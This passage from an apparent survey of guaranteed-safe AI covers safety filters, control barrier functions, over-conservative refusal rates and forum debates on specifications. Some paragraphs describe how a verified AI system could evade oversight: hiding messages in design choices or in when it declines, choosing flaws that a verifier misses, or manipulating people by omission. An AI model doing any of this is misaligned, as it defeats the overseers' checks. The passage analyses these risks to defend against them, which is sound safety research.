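To find the largest robust invariant set, engineers start with every state that meets the specification, here −1 to 1. They remove each state from which no correction keeps the next state in the set for every possible disturbance. Removing those states may leave others without a safe correction, so they repeat the process until nothing changes. In this example, the interval runs from −r to r, and each round reduces r to (r + 0.6 − d)/1.5 unless r is already smaller than that.

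| Largest disturbance d | Largest robust invariant set |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 0.45 | empty |

The set shrinks steadily until d = 0.4 and then vanishes, because it must be wide enough to contain the disturbance. A one-step check would miss this, because at d = 0.45 a reactor that is exactly on target will be within 0.45 of it at the next step, well inside the limit. But five disturbances in the same direction push the deviation to 0.45, 0.53, 0.64, 0.81 and 1.06, even with the controller applying its maximum correction.

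When the robust invariant set is empty, no policy is safe indefinitely, including doing nothing. If the reactor can shut down into a state that stays safe without control, the set always contains at least that state. As the disturbances grow, the set shrinks towards the states from which the controller can still complete a shutdown.

For complex systems, exact trimming is usually impractical. Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to find both the controller and its safe region in *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*. Their learned model predicts a range of next states, which is wide where the model has little data, and they train against the worst corners of that range. In simulations of balancing a pendulum upright with limited torque, the safe region grew as they added data. Since checking the corners can miss a worse case elsewhere, they also test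 the result on many sampled states. If it fails, they keep the previous controller.

### When no input is provably safe

*Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) derives an exact condition for when a controller with an uncertain model has any safe input. It uses a *control barrier function*, a number B that is positive or zero when the system is safe. For a car following another, B might be the gap between them minus the distance the following car covers in 1.8 seconds. The controller may let B fall, but more and more slowly as B approaches zero.

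The car's model is uncertain, so the controller uses a Gaussian process to estimate how B will change. This statistical method gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is larger where there is little data. An input passes only if the predicted safety margin exceeds β standard deviations, where β sets the level of confidence.

In the simplest case there is one input u, such as braking force, and the errors are unrelated. The test is then

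v + wu ≥ √(a² + b²u²).

Here v is the predicted margin without braking, and w is how much each unit of braking adds to it. The uncertainty without braking is a, and b describes how fast the uncertainty grows with braking (both include the factor β). If w is larger than b, the margin eventually grows faster than the uncertainty, so braking hard enough always passes the test. If w is smaller than b, a safe input exists exactly when v is positive and

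(v/a)² + (w/b)² ≥ 1.

For example, let v = 3, w = 4 and a = b = 5. The sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so only u = 4/3 passes, and only just. Braking less adds too little margin, and braking more adds too much uncertainty. Not braking at all fails because the margin of 3 is less than the uncertainty of 5. If a and b rise by 1 per cent, no input passes. As uncertainty grows, doing nothing therefore fails much earlier than moderate braking, which is the last input to pass. The condition puts no limit on u, but real brakes have a maximum force, so a car can run out of safe inputs sooner than the formula implies.

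Castañeda and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated car with a target speed of 24 metres per second, following a car travelling at 14. Their initial model had half the car's true mass, and a controller that used this model without allowing for error broke the safety limit after about seven seconds. They fitted the first Gaussian process to the data from that run and then ran the cautious controller. They stopped each run when no input passed the test, which always happened before the car became unsafe. After seven runs and 189 data points, the controller completed the drive and closely matched a controller that used the true model.

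The early runs show why approving inputs one step at a time isn't enough. Each input was provably safe, but the car still reached a state where no input was provably safe. Collecting the first data also required an unsafe run, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a power grid. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (Aali and Liu, 2024) gives exact feasibility conditions for systems whose inputs affect safety less directly, such as when a force changes position only through acceleration.

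### The freezing robot

Robots moving through crowds were an early example of how uncertainty about the future can paralyse a planner. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause considered a robot that predicts where each pedestrian might be over the next few seconds. The further ahead it predicts, the wider each pedestrian's range of possible positions becomes. Eventually these ranges cover every way forward, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause called this the **freezing robot problem**.

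Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each pedestrian more accurately would not solve the problem. In a dense enough crowd, a planner that assumes nobody will make room finds no gap for the robot, even if it knows everyone's path perfectly. People get through crowds because others step aside, so Trautman and Krause's planner predicts the movements of the robot and the crowd together. In a 2015 paper with Jeremy Ma and Richard Murray, they reported 488 runs through real crowds. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best planner, so the more pessimistic predictions made the robot less safe as well as less useful.

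The result matters for the proposal to model each person as a set of possible behaviours. The robot will freeze in a crowd if the set allows everyone to ignore it, but if the set assumes cooperation, the proof no longer covers a pedestrian who is looking at a phone or deliberately blocking the way. Trautman and Krause's planner relies on people usually cooperating, which is good evidence that cooperation is likely but not that every possible person will cooperate.

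### Learned world models as safety filters

More recent robots use world models learned from camera images. A neural network compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. A safety filter uses these predictions to check each action the robot's main controller proposes, and replaces any that look unsafe. Experiments with these filters measure how much less useful work robots do as the filters become more cautious, but none provides the kind of proof that guaranteed-safe AI demands.

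*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the action as a failure even if the predicted outcome looks harmless. The paper sets the threshold using recordings kept out of training so that the filter seldom rejects familiar situations, but this doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect every unfamiliar one.

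The researchers tested the threshold on a simulated car, using training data that contained only safe driving. Because they knew the car's true dynamics, they could compute exactly which states were safe and check the filter's judgements against the results.

| Threshold on disagreement | Safe states wrongly rejected | Unsafe states wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 15% | 3% |
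| Calibrated value | 7% | 5% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 1% | 56% |

Tightening the calibrated threshold doubled the number of safe states wrongly rejected and removed few dangerous errors. Loosening it by the same amount caused many more dangerous errors. The calibrated value was a good compromise in this test, but the test measured only judgements about states, not how often the car would finish a journey at each threshold.

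Seo and colleagues tested two main controllers on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. One controller was trained by trial and error, the other to imitate demonstrations. A harder version of the task varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. The figures below are the percentages of attempts that succeeded, failed and ran out of time, in that order.

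| Blocks and controller | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trial and error | 58 / 41 / 1 | 72 / 20 / 8 |
| Standard, imitation | 52 / 44 / 4 | 57 / 15 / 28 |
| Varied, trial and error | 48 / 52 / 0 | 64 / 22 / 14 |
| Varied, imitation | 17 / 58 / 25 | 38 / 31 / 31 |

The filter raised success in all four cases because some attempts that would have ended in a dropped block now succeeded, though others stalled. Caution can therefore improve both safety and usefulness when the main controller is careless, but too much caution makes the system less useful. A variant of the filter that also reacted to ordinary randomness reduced failures on the first task from 20 to 18 per cent, but success fell from 72 to 54 per cent and 28 per cent of attempts ran out of time.

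On a real robot arm, researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the arm had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower still fell in 8 per cent of the replays with a filter that accounted for the world model's uncertainty, compared with 82 per cent with a filter that treated the model's predictions as correct. If even the first filter's replacement action is too uncertain, the system stops the robot, which is the plainest form of do-nothing solution, and requests help. This happened when the camera images looked very different from the training data.

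Disagreement between networks is an unreliable sign of error, because they can all be wrong in the same way. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulates a car that enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions still agreed, and the car crashed under Seo and colleagues' filter. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras then show. They put a ball around the next predicted latent state, with a radius based on recent errors, and judge the action by the least safe point in the ball. The ball grew when the car began to slip, and the filter steered the car away in time.

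Cao and Bansal then had a simulated arm place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, and disrupted the world model by changing its time step or delaying its images. Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but it often classed the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often, though it left more attempts unfinished than it did without the disruptions. They cap the radius of the ball of latent states because a larger ball guards against more errors but includes states that correspond to nothing physical. They describe this trade-off but don't report how changing the cap affects success.

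Their coverage guarantee is also much weaker than a verifier would need. With their settings, it allows the true latent state to fall outside the ball in about 32 per cent of 1,000 steps, and even this limit holds only with 95 per cent probability. If the model had a 0.3 chance of being wrong at each step, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ would be below one in 1,000 after 20 steps. Most of these misses do no harm, so the filter can work well in practice, but they rule out a proof that relies on the ball containing the true state.

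*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps the set small in a different way. It trains a network to find the most harmful disturbance for the current latent state and action, with penalties for straying from the original prediction or from familiar data. The design doesn't link the disturbance at one step to the disturbance at the next, so an error that persists across steps but whose effects cancel out could still look dangerous.

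*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) has the most complete measurements of how often cautious safety filters refuse safe actions. In its simulation, a ball has to reach a goal in a maze without touching the walls or a block that is visible only to the camera. Each filter's threshold is set so that it accepts a hazardous action with at most a chosen probability. The table shows how many safe actions two of the filters refuse as that probability falls. One filter uses the planner's latent state, and the other uses a separate network trained only to recognise hazards.

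| Permitted chance of accepting a hazardous action | Safe actions refused, planner's latent state | Safe actions refused, separate network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The difference arises because the planner's latent state leaves out the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter that used the planner's latent state treated both scenes the same in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. Such a filter can avoid a hazard that the latent state omits only by also rejecting every safe action that looks the same in that state.

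They also proved a lower limit on this loss for filters that group similar situations and actions into cells and give one answer per cell. To refuse every hazard in the data, such a filter must also refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a hazard. With 100 groups of latent states, this meant refusing at least 96 per cent of safe actions for the planner's latent state and 44 to 46 per cent for the separate network. The limit depends on how coarse the cells are, and the filters in the table do better because they can give different answers within a cell.

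Mootz and colleagues also ran the planner at the 2 per cent setting. Without a filter, it reached 72 per cent of the goals that the block didn't cut off, and 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision. With the filter based on the planner's latent state, collisions fell to 4 per cent of episodes, but the planner reached only 39 per cent of the goals and stalled on the rest. Because the separate network gave the filter better information about hazards, the planner again reached 72 per cent of the goals, and 7 per cent of episodes ended in a collision.

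Even the 2 per cent setting is too loose for a strong guarantee over many steps. About 17 per cent of the random actions in the data were hazardous, so a filter at this setting would accept a hazard about once every 300 steps. If the steps were independent, the probability of accepting no hazards in a 60-action episode would be only 82 per cent. Raising that probability to 99 per cent would require a setting of about 0.1 per cent, but the filter based on the planner's latent state already rejects two-thirds of safe actions at 0.2 per cent.

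A stricter setting also needs more data. To justify a setting of 0.1 per cent, the method needs at least 999 recorded hazards from separate episodes, but Mootz and colleagues had 598. For a 99 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps, it would need nearly 17,000.

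## Restricting the task so that a modest world model is enough

The maze experiments showed that if a filter's model omits a hazard, the filter can avoid it only by refusing every action that looks similar to the hazardous one. One remedy is to improve the model, and another is to choose a task for which a modest model includes everything relevant to safety. Dalrymple relied on the second remedy in the May 2024 exchange about paralysis on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

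### The paralysis exchange

The critic was apparently Joe Collman, who wrote the later replies on the same side of the argument. He reasoned that nobody knows exactly which safety specification is right, so a cautious developer might collect many candidates and require the AI system to act conservatively relative to all of them. He expected this to lead either to inaction or to the least-harmful path described earlier.

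Adding specifications shrinks the feasible set, just as adding world models does, and can even leave it empty. For example, if one candidate specification forbids the system from withholding a warning and another forbids it from changing anyone's mind, the system cannot satisfy both, even by staying silent.

Collman's main example was influence on people's minds. Dalrymple had proposed specifications based on boundaries, which forbid a system from intruding on a person in certain formally defined ways. Collman thought researchers could probably write such rules, but that the rules wouldn't separate welcome influences from unwelcome ones. A specification would need to let someone radically change their ideas without letting the system drive them insane, and Collman suspected that finding one that did would be about as hard as specifying everything people value.

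Dalrymple, who posts on the forum as davidad, agreed in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* that inaction was the most likely failure, but he thought developers could specify some valuable and ambitious tasks without causing it, such as building robots that install solar panels. The robots must not damage animals or irreversibly affect existing structures, and they may talk to people only through a highly structured script.

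The example is plausible because the restrictions reduce what the world model has to predict. If a robot can say anything, the model has to cover people's responses to anything, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰⁰ different 200-word messages. With a script of 30 sentences, reviewers can read everything the robot might say. The word "irreversibly" also matters, because mounting a panel usually means drilling into a roof. A rule against affecting structures at all would leave only the default action, whereas this rule permits holes that a roofer can fill. The clause about animals needs more work. Read literally, it protects the wasps under the tiles, and a robot that must guarantee their safety will never start the job.

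Dalrymple conceded that these tasks, which are the easiest to specify, may not end the acute risk period, the time during which advanced AI could still cause an irreversible catastrophe. This is a large concession, because elsewhere on the forum he names ending that period, by defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings, as his favourite goal for a safe AI system. He put the chance that his overall plan would work in time at about 30 per cent.

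### Keeping the world off a single path

Dalrymple's remedy for the least-harmful path is to penalize the system for changing more about the future than the goal requires. The penalty compares two probability distributions over possible futures. The first describes what happens if the system acts. The second covers the futures that might have happened anyway, limited to those in which the goal is met. The system should choose the policy that brings the first distribution closest to the second.

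Suppose the goal is an hour without a blackout. Household demand could follow any of 1,024 patterns, all equally likely and all compatible with the goal. Dalrymple's reply doesn't specify a measure of closeness, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is a natural candidate. By that measure, a dispatch that prevents blackouts and doesn't change household demand has a divergence of zero, while rationing that forces demand into a single pattern has a divergence of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

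Collman replied that the penalty can hurt as well as help. People want many facts to be very likely that the specification doesn't mention, because it leaves out much of what they care about. The penalty handles part of this. Suppose the specification doesn't mention hospitals, but they keep their power in 9,999 out of 10,000 of the filtered futures. A policy that is certain to cut their power then has a divergence of at least 13 bits.

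The penalty works badly when the goal is unusual. Suppose the goal is to halve a country's carbon emissions within a year. Most of the futures in which that would have happened anyway probably involve a war or an economic collapse, so a system that tried to match them would be aiming for a war or a collapse. The penalty is much safer for goals that ordinary events could achieve. With the solar-panel robots, for example, the filtered futures are mostly ones in which somebody hired more installers.

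In Dalrymple's design, the top-level system runs for only days before human operators decide whether to deploy it again, and it hands most jobs to narrower systems with much shorter time limits. Collman's objection to such limits holds unless the specification also covers the state the system leaves behind. For example, a robot whose objective ends on Friday has no reason to seal a bolt hole that won't leak until November. Builders can require every hole to pass a water test because they know which measurements predict later damage, but nobody has a comparable list of measurements for a system that changes laws or people's beliefs.

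### What the system may tell people

Dalrymple largely accepted Collman's point about mental influence. He thought that until someone solves the full problem of aligning AI with human values, the most capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance. This rules out general-purpose chatbots at that level of capability. He argued that very rapid economic growth doesn't require them, because people could use the systems by agreeing on specifications and safeguards for each narrow deployment.

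Collman answered that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly, so the approach offers less assurance than the words "guaranteed safe" suggest. Dalrymple had himself raised one way this could happen. A system asked for an engineering design could hide harmful messages in details that don't affect safety, then prove that the design meets the specification. He expected that penalising both needless complexity and biased choices among equally complex designs during training would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025.

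Collman doubted any safety guarantee that rests on reducing one simple quantity. For example, a system can manipulate people by leaving out information, which adds no complexity. Collman accepted that reducing some simple quantities to an extreme degree might guarantee safety, but expected a system restricted this way to do nothing useful. The same penalties could also remove helpful behaviour that nobody thought to ask for.

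Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a stricter defence against hidden messages. The system must prove that its solution is the only correct one. It can then only give that solution or decline, so each response carries at most one bit of information.

Engineering problems rarely have a single solution. If 1,024 designs meet the requirements, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Engineers could add a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the cheapest design, but the system would then have to prove that nothing cheaper works, which is usually much harder than proving that one design is safe. Whenever it failed to find the proof, it would have to decline. Ammann suggests capping the information in the choice when requiring a unique solution is too demanding. Even one bit per decision adds up. A grid controller that makes 288 decisions a day could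 send 288 bits by choosing when to decline, enough for about 36 characters of text.

### Safe code and flawed code

Narrowing the task helps only if the world model can distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones within that task. In another discussion of the framework, a commenter who was apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that caution can't replace this ability. Suppose an AI system writes software, and some of its programs contain a zero-day, a security flaw that defenders don't yet know about. If the world model can't distinguish these programs from sound ones, a cautious verifier has to block all code. The commenter thought that a world model able to do this would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI itself.

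Suppose, for illustration, that one program in 1,000 has a serious flaw and the specification allows a risk of one in a million. A model that can't tell the programs apart assigns each a risk of one in 1,000, so the verifier rejects them all. To approve any, the verifier needs a test that sound programs pass and that catches at least 99.9 per cent of flawed ones. If the AI is trying to get a flaw past the verifier, the test has to catch 99.9 per cent of the flaws the AI would choose, which are likely to be the hardest to find.

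Joar Skalse, a co-author of the framework paper, replied that the world model has to predict only the variables that matter to the safety specification, and only for the outputs the AI might produce. It doesn't have to predict the world as well as the AI does. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting how its users will behave. Skalse thought rules such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might not need a very detailed model either.

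Skalse also gave the example of chess, where learning the rules is far easier than learning to play well. A developer could train a network to predict which moves are legal and what they do, estimate how often it is wrong, and then verify that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. Human testers playing against the program would give much weaker evidence, because they might never find a strategy that beats it. Skalse acknowledged that the chess program might exploit the model's remaining errors. A low average error rate doesn't rule this out, since a strong player can steer towards the few positions the model gets wrong.

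Greenblatt was not persuaded that a shorter list of variables makes the problem easier, because any of them can depend on almost anything else. He compared it to building a text predictor only for lower-case scientific papers, which he thought would be as hard as building a general one. He also doubted that a readable world model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would be useful. Skalse agreed that it wouldn't help much with safety proofs, but said this was because GPT-3 has shallow abilities across many subjects, and proofs need deep ability in a narrow one. For example, a detailed model of the human body might make it possible to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. That model could constrain a drug-design system that also knew a lot about other subjects.

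### When a few variables are enough

Skalse's reply works when the rest of the world affects the variable in the specification only through a few measurable quantities. The load on a power line depends on the weather, the price of gas and whether a football final has gone to extra time, but only through the power that enters or leaves the network at each connection. A model that sets bounds on that power doesn't need to include those causes. Similarly, an earthquake affects a bridge through the movement of its foundations.

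Restricting the task works less well in the drug example. A chemical acts through its concentration in the body's tissues, but the harm may depend on a patient's genes or on another medicine, or may appear only after twenty years. A toxicologist can include all these possibilities in the uncertainty set, but very few drugs might then qualify for approval. Restricting the claim to a single dose in healthy adults would make a proof much easier but much less useful.

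Skalse's examples also leave part of the risk outside the proof. Someone has to estimate how often an earthquake will exceed the magnitude in the bridge's specification, and a secure protocol can't stop a user from reading a message aloud. Engineers can accept the earthquake risk partly because an earthquake's magnitude doesn't depend on the bridge's weaknesses. A capable AI system that optimises against a specification, however, may well find whatever the specification omits.

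Open-ended work, such as running a company or advising a government, has no comparable short list of quantities. A contract or a speech can affect public safety in thousands of ways, many of them through other people's decisions, so Greenblatt's objection succeeds here. Ammann accepts much the same limit. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

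The objection is weaker for software than it first appears. The developer can require the AI to supply a proof with each program that it has no flaws of certain kinds, so the verifier doesn't need to be good at finding flaws. Ammann cites seL4, a fully verified operating-system core, and a programme at DARPA, the US military research agency, that used formal methods to remove exploitable bugs. Both took a lot of expert labour, which AI can now reduce. Greenblatt agreed that such checks help, but he wanted to see an interesting case in which conventional tools fail and a purpose-built world model succeeds.

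Ammann's proposed screen for synthetic DNA could be such a case. Andrew Dickson argued that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need this much detail. To guarantee that a virus can't infect a person, a model would examine every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, it would simulate a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius and check whether the viral protein could help the virus get in.

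This test is very cautious and would also block some useful gene therapies and drugs, because these bind to human cells too. To allow some of these, Ammann would build a library of antibodies that neutralise each potentially dangerous protein. The machine would then refuse only the sequences for which no antibody works. The antibodies make more of the possible outcomes acceptable without reducing the uncertainty about what a sequence might do.

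Ammann says that the whole scheme is beyond present capabilities. Even if it worked, it would cover only one route to harm. A toxin gene can be dangerous without helping a virus enter a cell, and a wheat disease doesn't involve human cell membranes. Each would need its own specification and model.

### People who may do anything

Ammann defends overapproximation by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature is 20 or 49, and safety proofs need accuracy more than exactness. But a prediction that it will stay below 5,000 degrees would also be accurate, and a verifier that relied on it would approve almost nothing.

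The verifier's approximations can loosen a prediction further. To check a system with infinitely many states, it usually groups them into a finite number of cells. Suppose a line carries 94.5 megawatts, its limit is 100, and the load can change by at most 3 before the next decision. If the verifier records only that the load is between 90 and 100, it must allow for 103 and reject the plan. With cells 1 megawatt wide, the worst case is 98 and the plan passes. But for 20 lines, making the cells a tenth as wide produces 10²⁰ times as many combinations. Dalrymple accepts that tighter bounds take more computing time, and that a valid bound may not be tight enough.

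Modelers are most tempted to use a loose model when it has to include people. A model that lists what each person might do, without assigning probabilities, is **nondeterministic** about people, and it can be very loose.

Suppose a power line serves 500 homes. Each has a main fuse that limits it to 20 kilowatts, and each draws 2 kilowatts on average at the evening peak. An engineer who models the residents as free to do anything needs to know only the fuse rating, and the model stays valid whatever appliances they use. But the model also includes an evening on which every home draws its maximum, so the line passes verification only if it can carry 10 megawatts, when it normally carries 1.

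Averaging can remove most of that excess. If demand in each home varies independently, with a standard deviation of 2 kilowatts, the total has a standard deviation of only about 45 kilowatts. A limit of 1.25 megawatts then leaves a margin of more than five standard deviations. Ammann considers the framework less suitable for problems that depend on individual behaviour in ways that don't average out.

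The controller's own actions can make the averages inaccurate. If it announces cheap electricity from 7 p.m. and 500 cars begin charging at 7 kilowatts each, the line must carry another 3.5 megawatts. Engineers could forbid the controller from sending prices to customers, or let it send them to only 50 homes at a time. Both rules limit what the controller can do but keep its model of people simple.

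Dalrymple hoped that deep uncertainty about human behaviour, combined with a penalty for diverging from the normal course of events, would also discourage an AI system from spreading propaganda. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked how this would work, since almost anything useful the system does has butterfly effects on the future, and the penalty has to permit those while still forbidding propaganda.

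A nondeterministic model of voters keeps the system from relying on persuasion to reach its goal. A plan that succeeds only if an advertisement persuades voters fails verification, because the model includes voters who ignore the advertisement. But the model doesn't distinguish between the effects of an advertisement and a new street lamp on an election, since it permits any vote after either. A penalty would therefore either forbid both, if it were based on the worst case, or allow both, if it disregarded voters' reactions. Separating them requires modeling what changes people's minds, which nondeterminism was supposed to make unnecessary.

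Keeping people out of the task is often easier than modeling their behavior. A robot on a fenced-off roof needs only a sensor that stops it if someone climbs up, whereas in a crowded street it would need a model of what pedestrians will do. The solar-panel example benefits from this restriction as much as from the script.

### ARIA's criteria as a filter

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme restricts its applications in a similar way. Its criteria include an economic threshold and whether the domain is known in principle, is predictable in principle and has an existing baseline.

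The better a domain is understood, the smaller the uncertainty set can be at the start. For a power grid, the laws of electricity are settled, and most unknowns are numbers such as the capacity of a line. In a domain without settled science, the set has to include different possible laws, and nobody can be sure that the right one is among them.

The uncertainty set grows more slowly in predictable domains. If an error doubles every hour, an uncertainty of 1 per cent becomes 128 per cent after seven hours. Ammann therefore excludes domains dominated by chaotic dynamics. A system can sometimes still work in such a domain if it plans a few minutes ahead, then measures again, and never needs a longer guarantee.

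If the verifier approves nothing, the system can fall back on an existing baseline, which has records showing how well it works. Developers can also measure usefulness against this baseline, though it doesn't make the uncertainty set any smaller.

The tasks discussed so far compare roughly as follows.

| Task | Known in principle | Predictable in principle | Existing baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch | Yes | Mostly, over short periods | Human operators |
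| Solar-panel robots | Yes | Yes, if people keep clear | Human installers |
| DNA screen for viral entry | Partly | Probably, for each pair of proteins | Screening against lists of known pathogens |
| Proof that a drug is harmless | Partly | Varies between patients | Animal and clinical trials |
| General-purpose chatbot | No | No | None that covers all its uses |

Ammann lists electricity grids, supply chains and research processes as good fits. Supply chains seem to meet the second criterion less well than grids do, because a rumour of a shortage can lead thousands of buyers to order at once.

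These criteria concern what can be modelled in principle, so a domain can meet them and still need a large uncertainty set until someone collects the data. The physics of a rooftop solar panel is well known, but the grid model in the earlier example failed because nobody had recorded that the panels were there. ARIA's spending on modelling tools should help engineers write better models, but they will still need the measurements.

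A simplified model can also work well without providing a guarantee. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but the approximation has no certified limit on its error, so a verifier couldn't use it as it stands.

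### Many narrow systems

Dickson also objects more broadly that guarantees in a few tidy domains would do little about the most serious risks from AI. Ammann answers that securing software, power and water supplies would make it harder for a hostile person or AI system to cause a catastrophe. She also expects one workflow to produce many narrow systems, which together could cover a wide range of activity.

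Verifying each application separately is a better answer to paralysis than trying to verify one general system, since each application can have a small model and a suitable default action. But separate guarantees don't automatically cover what the systems do in combination. Suppose Dalrymple's robots fit solar panels to every roof in a neighbourhood, and a verifier shows that each installation harms no animals and damages no buildings. On the next sunny afternoon, the panels push an extra 5 megawatts onto a power line whose controller was proven safe only for last month's network. The line is overloaded even though both systems met their specifications. To prevent this, the robots' specification must require them to report each panel to the grid operator before switching it on.

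## Weighting world models by plausibility and learning from data

Under a robust constraint, a model that fits ten years of measurements counts the same as one that somebody added out of caution. One can instead keep both models but weight them by how well they explain the data, so that poorly supported models lose influence as evidence comes in.

In a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Yoshua Bengio gave the example of a robot facing two doors, with two theories that fit everything it has seen. Under one theory, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the other, it gets cake on the left and nothing on the right. If the theories are equally likely and the robot picks one to believe, it has a 25 per cent chance of killing people. If it considers both, it goes right. Plain worst-case reasoning is enough here because the right-hand door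 is harmless under both theories. With thousands of theories, each door will usually be deadly under at least one of them.

### The cautious theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that checks each action just before an AI system takes it. They imagine a committee of experts in which one member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote is dangerous if the correct member is in the minority. Deferring to whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but it lets the least sensible member decide. The guardrail therefore considers both how much harm a theory predicts and how plausible the theory is.

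Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ). After seeing data D, the system computes its posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gave to the data:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

For a proposed action, each theory also gives a probability of harm, h(τ). The **cautious theory** is the one with the largest product P(τ | D) × h(τ). The guardrail blocks the action if the cautious theory's h(τ) is above the limit.

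Suppose the action is to discharge a battery on the grid and the limit is 0.05. Under theory A, the line is in good condition. Under B, it is weaker than the records show, and under C, a faulty relay will probably cut the supply. The table shows two possible states of the evidence.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Posterior, weaker evidence | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
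| Product | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.009 |
| Posterior, stronger evidence | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Product | 0.0009 | 0.00198 | 0.0009 |

With the weaker evidence, C is the cautious theory, and the guardrail blocks the discharge because C's harm probability of 0.9 is above the 0.05 limit. With the stronger evidence, B is the cautious theory, and the guardrail allows the discharge because B's harm probability is 0.02. Using the worst case over all three theories would block the discharge both times. Averaging the harm probabilities, weighted by the posteriors, gives about 0.012 with the weaker evidence and 0.004 with the stronger, so the discharge would be allowed both times.

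If A's posterior stays at 0.90, C stops being the cautious theory when its own posterior falls below about 0.0022. The guardrail's estimate of harm then drops abruptly from 0.9 to 0.02, which changes its verdict.

### When the guarantee holds

The first theorem covers independent observations drawn from a fixed distribution. It says that after enough data, the cautious theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. The proof is short. Let τ* be the true theory, c the cautious one and p the posterior. With enough data, τ* becomes the most probable theory, so p(τ*) ≥ p(c). Then

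p(τ*) h(c) ≥ p(c) h(c) ≥ p(τ*) h(τ*).

The second inequality holds because c has the largest product. Dividing by p(τ*) gives h(c) ≥ h(τ*).

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and the system can't determine from its posteriors whether it has enough. If C is true in the example with stronger evidence, the guardrail approves an action with a 90 per cent chance of harm. This is consistent with the theorem because C isn't yet the most probable theory.

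A controller's own choices also affect what it observes, so its data are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior, 1/p(τ*), never rises on average. They compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1 per cent chance of ever rising a hundredfold, buying the share and waiting for that rise would be profitable on average. By the same reasoning, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

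The guardrail can therefore discard very improbable theories with a known risk of discarding the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in this set from the first observation onwards with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest harm probability under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true harm probability.

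If each theory in the battery example has a prior of one third, α must be below 0.0033 for 99 per cent confidence, so we can set it to 0.003. The guardrail then keeps C and refuses the discharge with the weaker evidence, but drops C and approves the discharge with the stronger evidence. These verdicts match those of the cautious theory, but they now come with a guarantee that doesn't depend on an unknown amount of data. A cruder bound in the same paper divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. With the weaker evidence, this gives 2.7, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1.

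Both theorems require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. To show what can go wrong when it isn't, the paper considers a fair coin and a system with only two theories, one that the coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and in the other. If only one of them predicts harm, the guardrail's verdict can also keep changing.

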